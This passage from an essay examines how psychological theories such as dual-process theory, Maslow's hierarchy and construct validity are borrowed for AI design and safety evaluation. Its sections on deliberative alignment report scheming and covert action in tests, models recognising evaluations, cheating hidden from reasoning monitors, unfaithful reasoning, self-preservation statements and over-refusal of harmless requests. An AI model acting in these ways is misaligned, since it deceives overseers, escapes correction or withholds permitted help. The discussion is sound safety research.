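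The child's care also depends on a rule that it can't change. Balogh has no general proof that the child would keep the rule if it could remove it. In this respect the system is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to Hinton's mother, who would keep caring because she wanted to. In a variation where the child could switch off its mother during its upbringing, Balogh calculated how small the reward for caring would have to be, relative to the child's own reward, for the child to do so.

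One problem in training would probably matter in larger systems too. When the mother learned mainly from what the child usually did, her error appeared to be about one in a million. When Balogh checked her judgment of every possible action in every situation, the error was between 13% and 27%. Teaching her about actions the child hadn't chosen removed the gap. Engineers can check every situation in a world with a few thirsty people, but they can't list every situation in which a superintelligence might have to look after us.

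## System 1 and System 2 in AI design and safety training

Dual-process theory, which separates fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, was the most cited psychological theory in Jiang and colleagues' survey of AI research. Many researchers now use the theory's term for slow thinking, "System 2", to describe how reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI has trained its reasoning models to reason about written safety rules, partly because it thinks models make some unsafe choices by answering too quickly.

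### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. The usual explanation is that System 1, or fast thinking, produces the wrong answer, and people find the right one only if System 2, or slow thinking, checks it.

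The psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans distinguished two kinds of reasoning process in 1975. Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999 as neutral terms for use across a family of similar theories, and Daniel Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made them famous in 2011. By then, Evans and Stanovich had both stopped using the labels. They explain in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) that the labels suggest the brain has exactly two systems, whereas fast thinking probably comes from many. They prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes.

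They also shortened the list of differences. Popular accounts give each system a long list of features, and some add that System 1 is an old, animal mind underneath a newer human one, much like MacLean's layers. Evans and Stanovich keep only a few features as definitions and treat the rest as tendencies:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By definition | Runs by itself, without working memory | Needs working memory, supports thinking about hypothetical situations |
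| Often, but not always | Fast, unconscious, biased | Slow, conscious, correct |

Evans and Stanovich reject the beliefs that Type 1 processes cause every bias, that Type 2 processes always give correct answers, and that a fast answer must come from Type 1. An AI designer who assumes that slower thinking is more accurate is therefore relying on the popular version of the theory.

### Do the features go together?

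In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that psychologists should abandon the division of mental processes into two types. They considered whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. They said nobody had shown that these four features go together, and that there were good reasons to think they don't. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* describes one of their examples, the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem. "10 cents" comes to mind only if a person is trying to solve the problem, so the process is intentional. But people can't make some other number come to mind first, so it is also uncontrollable.

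Evans, Stanovich, Gordon Pennycook, Wim De Neys and Valerie Thompson replied that Melnikoff and Bargh were attacking an outdated list, and that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that divides thinking in two. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a feature that correlates with nothing else can't predict anything. They also quoted recent papers in which their critics had described fast thinking as quick, autonomous and undemanding in the same sentence.

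That was a good reply to the letter, but it doesn't refute the view that the features go together imperfectly. How closely they go together may vary by task. Sherman and Klein (2023) conclude that researchers have to test which features a process has rather than assume them.

De Neys has since made larger changes to the theory. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews experiments in which people answer a problem twice. They first have to respond quickly, often while memorising something else, and can then think for as long as they like. Most people who end up with the right answer had already given it the first time. In a large study by Lawson and colleagues, restricting deliberation on classic reasoning problems lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%. So deliberation helps, but people often get the right answer without it.

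De Neys also asks how the mind knows when to think harder. If System 2 has to notice that System 1 is wrong, it must already have worked on the problem, and then nothing is left to explain why it started. De Neys suggests that System 1 produces competing intuitions and that people deliberate when these are about equally strong. A possible formula for the uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of two intuitions, from 0 to 1. Suppose people start to deliberate when U goes above 0.7. If "10 cents" has a strength of 0.8 and "5 cents" has a strength of 0.3, U is 0.5 and the person just says 10 cents. If "5 cents" has a strength of 0.7, U is 0.9 and the person stops to think. Thinking changes the strengths, and it ends when U falls below the threshold again. But people don't always use this time to look for mistakes. They may use it to find a justification for the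 answer they already favour.

### SOFAI's fast and slow solvers

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, used the distinction in his December 2019 NeurIPS conference talk, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". He argued that neural networks had become good at things people do intuitively, such as recognising a face, and now needed the deliberate reasoning people use in unfamiliar situations.

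Grady Booch and colleagues proposed a more specific design in 2021, called SOFAI, for "Slow and Fast AI". In the version that Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, describe, a fast solver always answers first, using past experience, and reports how confident it is. A third component, the metacognitive module, then decides whether to run a slow solver as well. It does this in two phases:

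1. It accepts the fast answer if there isn't enough time or memory to continue, or if the fast solver's confidence is high enough for what is at stake.
2. Otherwise, it estimates how much more reward the slow solver would earn than the fast answer. It runs the slow solver only if this gain is greater than the cost of running it.

Suppose a good route for a delivery robot is worth 10 points, and the fast solver proposes a route with 60% confidence. The module multiplies these and values the fast route at 6 points. The slow solver has averaged 9 points on this task, but there is a 2-point penalty for the time it takes. Because the 3-point gain exceeds the penalty, the module runs the slow solver. At 80% confidence, the gain would be only 1 point, so the module would accept the fast route.

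This rule avoids De Neys's problem because the module consults records of past performance and doesn't need the slow solver's answer in advance. But Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues assume that the system has enough experience with exactly the same problem. On a new problem, when slow reasoning would be most useful, there would be no such records. The rule also depends on the fast solver reporting lower confidence when it might be wrong. A fast solver that reported 95% confidence that the ball costs 10 cents would never trigger a check.

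*Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) compares a SOFAI system with leading planning programs and reports that it solved a wider range of problems with an acceptable trade-off between time and accuracy. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a newer version that uses an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one.

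It is hard to say how much of this success comes from Kahneman's ideas. Programmers have long written software that chooses among algorithms. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues say that SOFAI differs in how it characterises and controls its two kinds of solver. Comparing SOFAI with an ordinary algorithm selector that uses the same solvers and records would show whether that difference matters.

### Did the theory lead to reasoning models?

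Some evidence suggests that dual-process theory influenced the research behind reasoning models. In 2017, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber used the theory to design a program that played the board game Hex. A slow search looked many moves ahead, and a neural network learned to predict the moves that the search chose. The network's improved guesses then made the next search better. This copies the way people turn slow skills into fast ones with practice, as when they learn to read. But DeepMind developed a very similar method for AlphaGo Zero in the same year without the theory, and explained it as a form of policy iteration, a standard technique in reinforcement learning.

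Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, has also used the two systems to explain the value of letting a model think for longer. He had earlier built poker programs, and has said he began adding search to them after noticing that human players stopped to think about difficult hands while his program acted instantly. Anyone could learn that lesson from watching people play poker, without a theory of two systems.

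The methods themselves came mostly from experiments with language models. In 2022, researchers at Google found that models solved more maths problems if the examples in their instructions showed the working as well as the answer. Developers then began to train models to produce such reasoning. OpenAI describes o1 as a model trained with reinforcement learning to perform complex reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published more detail about its model R1-Zero. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the designated place. The reasoning grew longer during training, although DeepSeek had not specified a length.

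*From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as closely mimicking System 2. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) gives a similar account. These descriptions came after the models. Bengio had called for System 2 abilities several years earlier, but he had different methods in mind, such as networks that represent causes and combine a few abstract concepts at a time. Dual-process theory probably helped convince researchers that something was missing, and it gave them a name for it, but the evidence that the theory guided how they built it is much weaker.

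The popular theory also describes these models rather badly. In a reasoning model, the same network produces every word, whether it answers at once or writes ten pages first, and no second system takes over. The model can look back at those pages, so they serve as a memory. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* proposes in its title that human deliberation is similar. This proposal fits Evans and Stanovich's definition, which is based on working memory, better than it fits the idea of two rival systems.

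Developers let users adjust how much a model reasons, from none to high. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) compares the lowest setting to System 1 and the highest to System 2. But the settings form a continuum, and Evans and Stanovich warn against confusing two types of thinking with degrees of effort. The paper also reports that models still make systematic errors at high settings, and that these aren't always the errors people make.

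Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023 that as language models grew, they at first made more of the intuitive mistakes people make on problems like the bat and ball. But the ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers stopped them from writing out any reasoning. Like the people in De Neys's experiments, the models often reached the correct answer without the deliberation it was supposed to require.

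### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the main safety method based on slow reasoning. It gives two reasons why chatbots break their safety rules. They have to respond instantly, without time to think about difficult cases, and they have to work out the rules from large numbers of labelled examples because nobody shows them the text. The method addresses both:

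1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it requests together with the relevant safety rules, and it writes reasoning and answers that refer to those rules. A second model that can see the rules filters out poor examples.
3. They remove the rules from the instructions and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
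4. They use reinforcement learning, in which the second model scores the answers, to make the reasoning more effective.

An example from OpenAI shows why reasoning might help. A user sends a request in ROT13, a simple code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The user wants a way to take payments for a pornographic website without the police being able to trace them. The model decodes the message, recognises that the user is trying to get around its rules, and refuses. A model that answered without decoding the message would have little basis for refusing.

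OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones. This is impressive because many safety methods improve one at the expense of the other. However, *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* points out that o1 still scored only about 95% on one of the benchmarks.

The comparison also doesn't show whether slow thinking made o1 safer. o1's general training differed from that of the other models, and its safety training both taught it the text of the rules and gave it extra time to reason. Only the extra time relates to System 2. Learning the text of the rules might have made a fast model safer too.

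In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, applied the method to scheming, a more worrying problem. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. They then measured covert action, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that o3's rate of covert action fell from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 tests.

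That is about a thirtyfold reduction, but Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) warns that the models were increasingly able to recognise the tests. A model that reasons carefully about its situation may also be better at noticing when it is being tested, so some of the improvement could disappear when it believes no one is checking.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praises deliberative alignment as a way to get models to follow content rules but finds it frightening as a main strategy for alignment. He compares it to telling a person to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations. This is good advice for someone who shares the aims of whoever wrote the manual, but someone who doesn't will use the extra thought to pursue their own aims more effectively. One reader adds in a comment that manuals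 are incomplete. Operators of aircraft and industrial machines sometimes have to exceed a stated limit to prevent a disaster, and they know from other operators how much margin there is.

The method may also leave some of a model's earlier unsafe behavior in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models as teachers for six models that hadn't learned to reason. When they asked a trained model each harmful question eight times, many of the questions that had produced an unsafe answer got safe answers more than half the time. The unsafe answers usually contained reasoning too, so learning to reason about safety hadn't made the models consistent.

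Pathmanathan and Huang also found that when a model gave an unsafe answer, its internal activity was more like that of the original model, before safety training. They therefore selected, from eight answers, the one least like the original model's. Successful attacks fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but scores also fell by about 8% on a maths test and 11% on a test of general knowledge. Pathmanathan and Huang didn't use those tests to measure needless refusals, which preferring answers unlike the original model's could easily increase.

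### Is slower thinking safer?

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested the assumption directly. The researchers gave four medium-sized reasoning models 2,500 harmful requests, mostly difficult ones, and a larger number of harmless ones. They then trained a simple program to predict whether each model would refuse, using only the model's internal activity at the very start of its reasoning, before it had written anything that resembled deliberation. The predictions scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

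This doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless. We can often predict whether a student will solve an equation, but the student still has to do the working. Ri and colleagues' other experiments are more convincing. The researchers cut the reasoning off after the first fifth, had the model finish from there eight times, and found that the eight decisions nearly always agreed. On their scale, an even split between refusing and complying scores 1, and a 95–5 split scores 0.19. All four models averaged below 0.2. The first fifth of the reasoning could still have mattered, but the rest seldom changed the decision.

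They also compared each model's decisions with and without reasoning, which matched on 70% to 97% of requests. Reasoning made three of the models more willing to answer both harmless and harmful requests. It made the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, more likely to refuse both. None became better at telling the two apart.

In 15% to 34% of cases, the models' written reasoning appeared to shift from reasons to refuse toward reasons to help, or the reverse. Between 71% and 92% of these shifts had no measurable effect on the final decision, and most came when the decision was already practically certain. The rest usually moved the decision toward the new reasons, so real deliberation does occur, but rarely.

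Ri and colleagues then tried nine methods meant to make models think harder about safety. Here are some of the results:

| Model and method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on its own safety reasoning | 30.9% | 44.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think alone | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think with pauses for reflection | 38.0% | 43.5% |
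| GPT-OSS-20B alone | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies | 71.7% | 14.8% |

Most of the methods made the models more cautious or less cautious without making them more discerning. Reminding a model about safety during reasoning also tended to reduce reversals in its reasoning, including those that affected its answer. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the requests were harder than most, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. But OpenAI says it used deliberative alignment on GPT-OSS, and that model still refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

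Reasoning seems to help more when a model has to work out that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested cases where the harmful intent became clear only when a model connected pieces of information in a long text. More reasoning made the models safer at every length, especially with longer texts and more complicated connections. The gains shrank as reasoning increased, and some unsafe answers remained even at high effort.

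This result is compatible with Ri and colleagues' findings. If someone openly asks for help with a crime, a model can recognise the problem immediately, and ten more paragraphs of reasoning may add little. If the request is in code or spread over a hundred pages, the model must work out what is being asked. Ri and colleagues cite similar results from ordinary questions, where researchers could often read the final answer from a model's early activity if the question was easy, but less often if it was hard.

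*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found tasks on which models became less accurate the longer they reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more concern for self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. These were written statements, not attempts to avoid a shutdown, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model will become safer just by taking more time.

### Reading what a model thinks

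Slow reasoning has another advantage for safety because developers can read it, unlike human System 2 reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used one model to monitor another's written reasoning and caught much more cheating on programming tasks than by watching its actions alone. But when they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

The reasoning can be incomplete even without such penalties. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions that included a hint about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, it mentioned it in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. These results and Ri and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model's written reasoning can resemble the justifications De Neys describes, in which people defend an answer they have already chosen. A monitor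 can still catch a model that writes down a plan to deceive someone, but sensible remarks about safety aren't good evidence that the model decided for those reasons.

It is not yet clear how much deliberative alignment owes to System 2, because nobody has adequately separated the benefits of slow thinking from those of knowing the rules. Developers could train four versions of one model, one for each combination of with or without the text of the rules and with or without reasoning before the answer. They could then test each version on openly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the version that knew the rules but answered at once did as well as the one that also reasoned, the System 2 explanation would be wrong, although the training would still have worked. Results so far suggest that reasoning would help mainly with the disguised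 requests.

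## What evidence an imported framework should have

Developers could run that experiment without knowing how many kinds of thinking people have. In general, the evidence a borrowed framework needs depends on how the proposal uses it. An engineer who merely names a program after Freud's superego doesn't have to defend Freud. But someone who argues that a machine will be harmless because of how the human brain works has to show that the machine works that way too.

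### Names for parts of a program

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers against naming parts of their programs after mental abilities. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, "until proven innocent", assuming what he ought to show, and he is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that it implements part of understanding.

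In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell quotes this passage and also applies it to the names of tests. When programs outscored people on tests named after reading comprehension, a headline announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The programs had done better on a limited set of questions, and programs can answer many such questions by exploiting statistical patterns.

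Mitchell argues that these words mislead the public and can shape how experts think about their own systems, even when researchers mean them only as shorthand. IBM's scientists, for example, knew that Watson, their question-answering system, didn't read as people do. Mitchell is probably right, but a program full of names like G0034 would be very hard to maintain. More practically, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that human terms can be useful if writers state their scope explicitly and don't mistake a similar function for a similar underlying capacity.

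A psychological term used only as a label needs no evidence from psychology, but it shouldn't mislead people. One way to check is to replace it with a plain description. "The superego blocked 97 of 100 harmful plans" is just as informative if we write "plan checker" instead. But in "the agent has a superego, so it will hesitate to do wrong even where it has no rule", the conclusion depends on the name, because a plan checker gives us no reason to expect that hesitation.

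Developers can also test what a name leads people to expect. They could give two groups of 100 customers the same description of the checker, but call it a superego in one and a rule filter in the other. If 70 people in the first group and 30 in the second expected the checker to stop harmful plans that no rule covers, and it seldom did, the developers should stop calling it a superego.

Renaming a concept may leave the assumption behind it in place, which is why *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) examines assumptions as well as terminology. For example, a team could rename its robot's reptilian, limbic and rational layers to A, B and C and still assume that C will restrain A.

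### The scrambled-order test

If a framework determines how engineers build a system, the system should work better than a plainer one. The engineers also have to vary the specific part that came from the theory. Yan and colleagues didn't do this when they removed their whole motivation module.

A hypothetical hotel robot carries towels and meals to guests. Its designers publish a design with five needs, ordered loosely after Maslow's hierarchy: keeping its battery charged, avoiding collisions, helping other robots, delivering on time and learning new routes. The robot attends to a need only after it has met all the earlier ones. The designers simulate 1,000 deliveries and count how many arrive on time.

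They then test the same robot with the same needs in two other arrangements. In the first, they scramble the order. Five needs can be ordered in 120 ways, so there are 119 alternatives to the published order. Testing only one would be unfair, because it might put the battery last and leave the robot stranded. In the second, they drop the order and give each need a fixed weight, and the robot chooses the action with the highest weighted total. They set the weights using separate practice deliveries to avoid fitting them to the test.

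Here are some possible results, as percentages of deliveries on time:

| Published order | Average of the other orders | Weighted sum | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 80% | The published order helps |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | Strict priorities help, but this particular order doesn't |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | The order is better than most, but the robot does as well without one |
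| 90% | 90% | 90% | Neither the order nor strict priorities make a difference |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | Strict priorities do harm |
| 75% | 90% | 90% | The published order does harm |

Only the first result would favour building the robot around the published order. The designers would still need to find out why that order worked. It might have done well simply because it puts the battery first, which an engineer could have thought of without Maslow's theory. If the published order scored 90% and the other 23 orders with the battery first averaged 89%, the battery's position would explain nearly all of the advantage. With 1,000 deliveries, the remaining one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

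Even if the scrambled orders do worse on average, a few may do better than the published order, so the designers should check its rank among all 120. If order made no difference, the published order would have a 1 in 120 chance of coming first. First place would therefore be good evidence that the order suits this job, though not that Maslow was right about people. The designers would also have to try other buildings and jobs before recommending the order for robots in general.

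If they want to call the design safe, they have to measure safety too. Staff could order each version of the robot to stop 50 times while it is on its way to charge. If the published version obeyed 30 times and the weighted version 49 times, the published version's ten-point advantage in prompt deliveries wouldn't make up for its failures to stop.

### Testing a human test on machines

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain how to find out whether a test measures a trait that nobody can observe directly. They define such a trait, or construct, as "some postulated attribute of people". Researchers have to predict how someone with the trait will behave and how the trait relates to other traits, then check many of these predictions. Cronbach and Meehl call this web of predictions a nomological network.

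In their example, students' scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students hate to fail. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness and 0.68 with another anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition a less likely explanation.

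All of this evidence concerns people. A language model has no bodily signs of anxiety to measure, and it may give the same answers as an anxious student for entirely different reasons, so researchers have to check the predictions again for models. *Position* (2025) calls it an "ontological error" to treat a model's results on human tests as measurements of human-like traits, and recommends tests designed for AI. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, is less strict. He would start with well-supported theories of human abilities, partly because readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense, and would revise the network if abilities turn out to be related differently in models. This seems more useful than a ban, because researchers can find out where a human theory fails. They can also run one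 model on hundreds of tests, which few human volunteers would tolerate.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports such a check. The researchers gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in ordinary tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to a new city, and giving advice on moral dilemmas.

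When the researchers reworded the questions, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 people. But reversing the order of the answer options, which should hardly matter, changed many of the models' answers. One small Qwen model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and a small Llama model kept 28% on the racism test.

Scores on different questionnaires correlated roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Models that put more weight on authority scored higher on "benevolent" sexism, the view that women are pure and need protection (0.43), and those that put more weight on fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). Taken alone, these correlations might suggest that the tests worked.

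But the scores correlated weakly or negatively with the models' behaviour, and for sexism and racism the models that behaved worst tended to get the best scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its reference letters for women dwelt on qualities such as a "warm and generous spirit". Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement like "Women are too easily offended" may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't.

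With only seventeen models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.37, in either direction, about one time in seven. The behavioural measures may also be flawed, since the researchers judged the letters by counting stereotyped words. As Cronbach and Meehl point out, when two measures of a trait disagree, either measure could be wrong, or the idea of the trait could be. Whatever the cause, a company that wants fair reference letters should examine the letters themselves.

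Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) checked their behavioural measure on people in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. Ratings from 681 people had already linked many of the replies to particular values or personality traits. For eight models, they compared the traits that questionnaires suggested with the replies each model was most likely to write. Two questionnaires about the same values had an average correlation of 0.74, and two about personality correlated at 0.77. The correlations between questionnaires and likely replies averaged only 0.11 to 0.31.

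People's questionnaire answers did help predict which replies they identified with, so the replies weren't simply a bad measure. Song and colleagues also rewrote the questions to make their purpose less obvious, and the models' answers became less consistent. The models had apparently been matching their answers to what each question was about.

Psychologists' methods may transfer better than their questionnaires. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends applying psychologists' formal models of measurement to AI tests. Cronbach and Meehl also suggest comparing groups that ought to differ. Psychologists checked a scale of attitudes to the church, for example, by giving it to churchgoers and other people. This is easier with AI because developers can create the groups themselves. To check an honesty test, they could fine-tune one copy of a model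 to hide its programming mistakes and another on ordinary programming. If the copies scored 92 and 93 out of 100, the test would have failed to detect the dishonesty.

A test can also be useful without measuring a trait. Cronbach and Meehl note that an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about. If an extraversion questionnaire reliably predicted which models leak private data, a company could use it to choose a model, though those predictions alone wouldn't show that the model was extraverted.

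### Choosing what to train for

Developers who use a psychological theory as a training target should be able to explain why the behaviour they train is good without relying on the theory. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to answer like a "securely attached" person, a term from research on how children bond with their parents. Psychologists consider secure attachment healthy in people, but that is no reason to want it in a chatbot. A better reason would be that users should be able to end a conversation without feeling guilty. That reason would hold even if attachment theory turned out to be wrong, and the company could test whether users feel guilty when they leave.

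The company shouldn't test the chatbot with an attachment questionnaire, because it has just trained the chatbot to give that kind of answer. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argue that if coaching raises pupils' intelligence test scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the scores are a poor measure of intelligence. Several of Endo's models learned to write at nearly the highest moral stage and still gave deceptive answers at least half the time.

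The company could instead test the chatbot on 200 conversations unlike any in the training, such as ones where a user leaves mid-game or cancels a subscription. If the original chatbot pressed 60 of the users to stay and the trained one pressed 15, the training probably helped. Comparing these results with a third version, trained on the same number of plain examples of polite goodbyes, would show whether attachment theory contributed to the improvement. If that version pressed 14 users to stay, the theory added nothing measurable, though the chatbot still improved.

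### When an analogy supports a conclusion

When someone argues from the human mind to a machine, they usually rely on an analogy. In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good scientific analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains:

- The two things have observable similarities.
- In the familiar case, those similarities are causally related to the feature we want to infer in the new case.
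- We haven't found that the new case lacks anything essential to the familiar one.

Physicists used to reason about heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid, for example. A fluid keeps the same total quantity as it flows, but physicists discovered that heat doesn't. The analogy then no longer met Hesse's third condition, because a constant total quantity was central to the theory of fluids.

Hinton's example of a mother and baby doesn't easily meet the second condition. A mother is much more intelligent than her baby, just as a superintelligence would be much more intelligent than us, but her intelligence isn't what makes her care for the baby.

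According to the encyclopedia, Hesse's conditions are too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, such as their colour and crooked path. From these he inferred that pointed metal rods, which attracted electricity, would also attract lightning. He knew of no causal connection between the similarities and the attraction to points, so his argument failed Hesse's second condition, but it was still a good argument. The encyclopedia also notes that whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion.

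These are fair criticisms, but Franklin used the analogy as a reason to do a test, and ended his argument with "Let the experiment be made." An argument that a superintelligence will be safe often has to persuade people before anyone can test it, and a mistake could be much worse than a rod that fails to attract lightning. Stricter conditions are reasonable for such arguments.

An imported framework needs evidence that its premise is true of the machine. If a company builds a robot with three stacked controllers, it can truthfully say the robot has three layers, even though MacLean was wrong that people do. The company would still need to show that the top layer controls the others. A premise can also be true of people but false of machines. For example, people make worse decisions when they haven't slept, but that isn't evidence that a server would work better if it were switched off at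 night.

### The case for useful false theories

Some engineers will find these standards too demanding, and they have good arguments. False theories have led to excellent ideas. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who wrongly thought of heat as a fluid that is never created or destroyed, correctly worked out that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures it works between. The chemist Joseph Priestley called analogy "our best guide in all philosophical investigations".

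People also judge engineering by its results, not by what inspired the design. A new idea may need years of work before it beats a conventional method. Neural networks did worse than other techniques on many tasks for decades, and abandoning them at the first unfavourable comparison would have been a serious mistake. Even McDermott defended AI researchers for being willing to explore weird ideas, which he called "the only way to make progress".

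All of this is a good defence of inventing and developing ideas without prior evidence. A designer can take a list of needs from Maslow or from a dream and spend years improving it, but needs evidence to tell other people that the result works better or is safe. Carnot's conclusion is trustworthy today because later physicists derived it again without his false assumption.

Judging by results also works less well for safety than for usefulness, because the worst failures may be rare. An agent with a 0.3% chance of disabling its monitor on each task would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without ever doing so (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Over a million tasks, it would disable the monitor about 3,000 times. The agent may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, or after an upgrade makes it more capable. Developers therefore need an argument for why the agent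 will be safe in situations they haven't tested, and if that argument relies on a theory of how minds work, the theory has to be true of the agent.

Early testing is also more likely to save people years of work on a bad idea than to stifle a good one. The encyclopedia warns that an unproductive analogy can become entrenched as researchers produce data that fit it. Researchers who have spent three years building software and tests around five needs will be reluctant to learn that a scrambled order works just as well. Given a working simulation, they could run the scrambled-order test in the first month with fairly little effort.

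McDermott also mocked researchers who put off the test. As Ireson-Paine recounts, he described one who identifies the faults in version I of a program and then acts as if version II were already written, which discourages anyone else from doing the work. A designer who promises to compare the needs with a plain weighted sum in the next version still has no evidence that the needs help.
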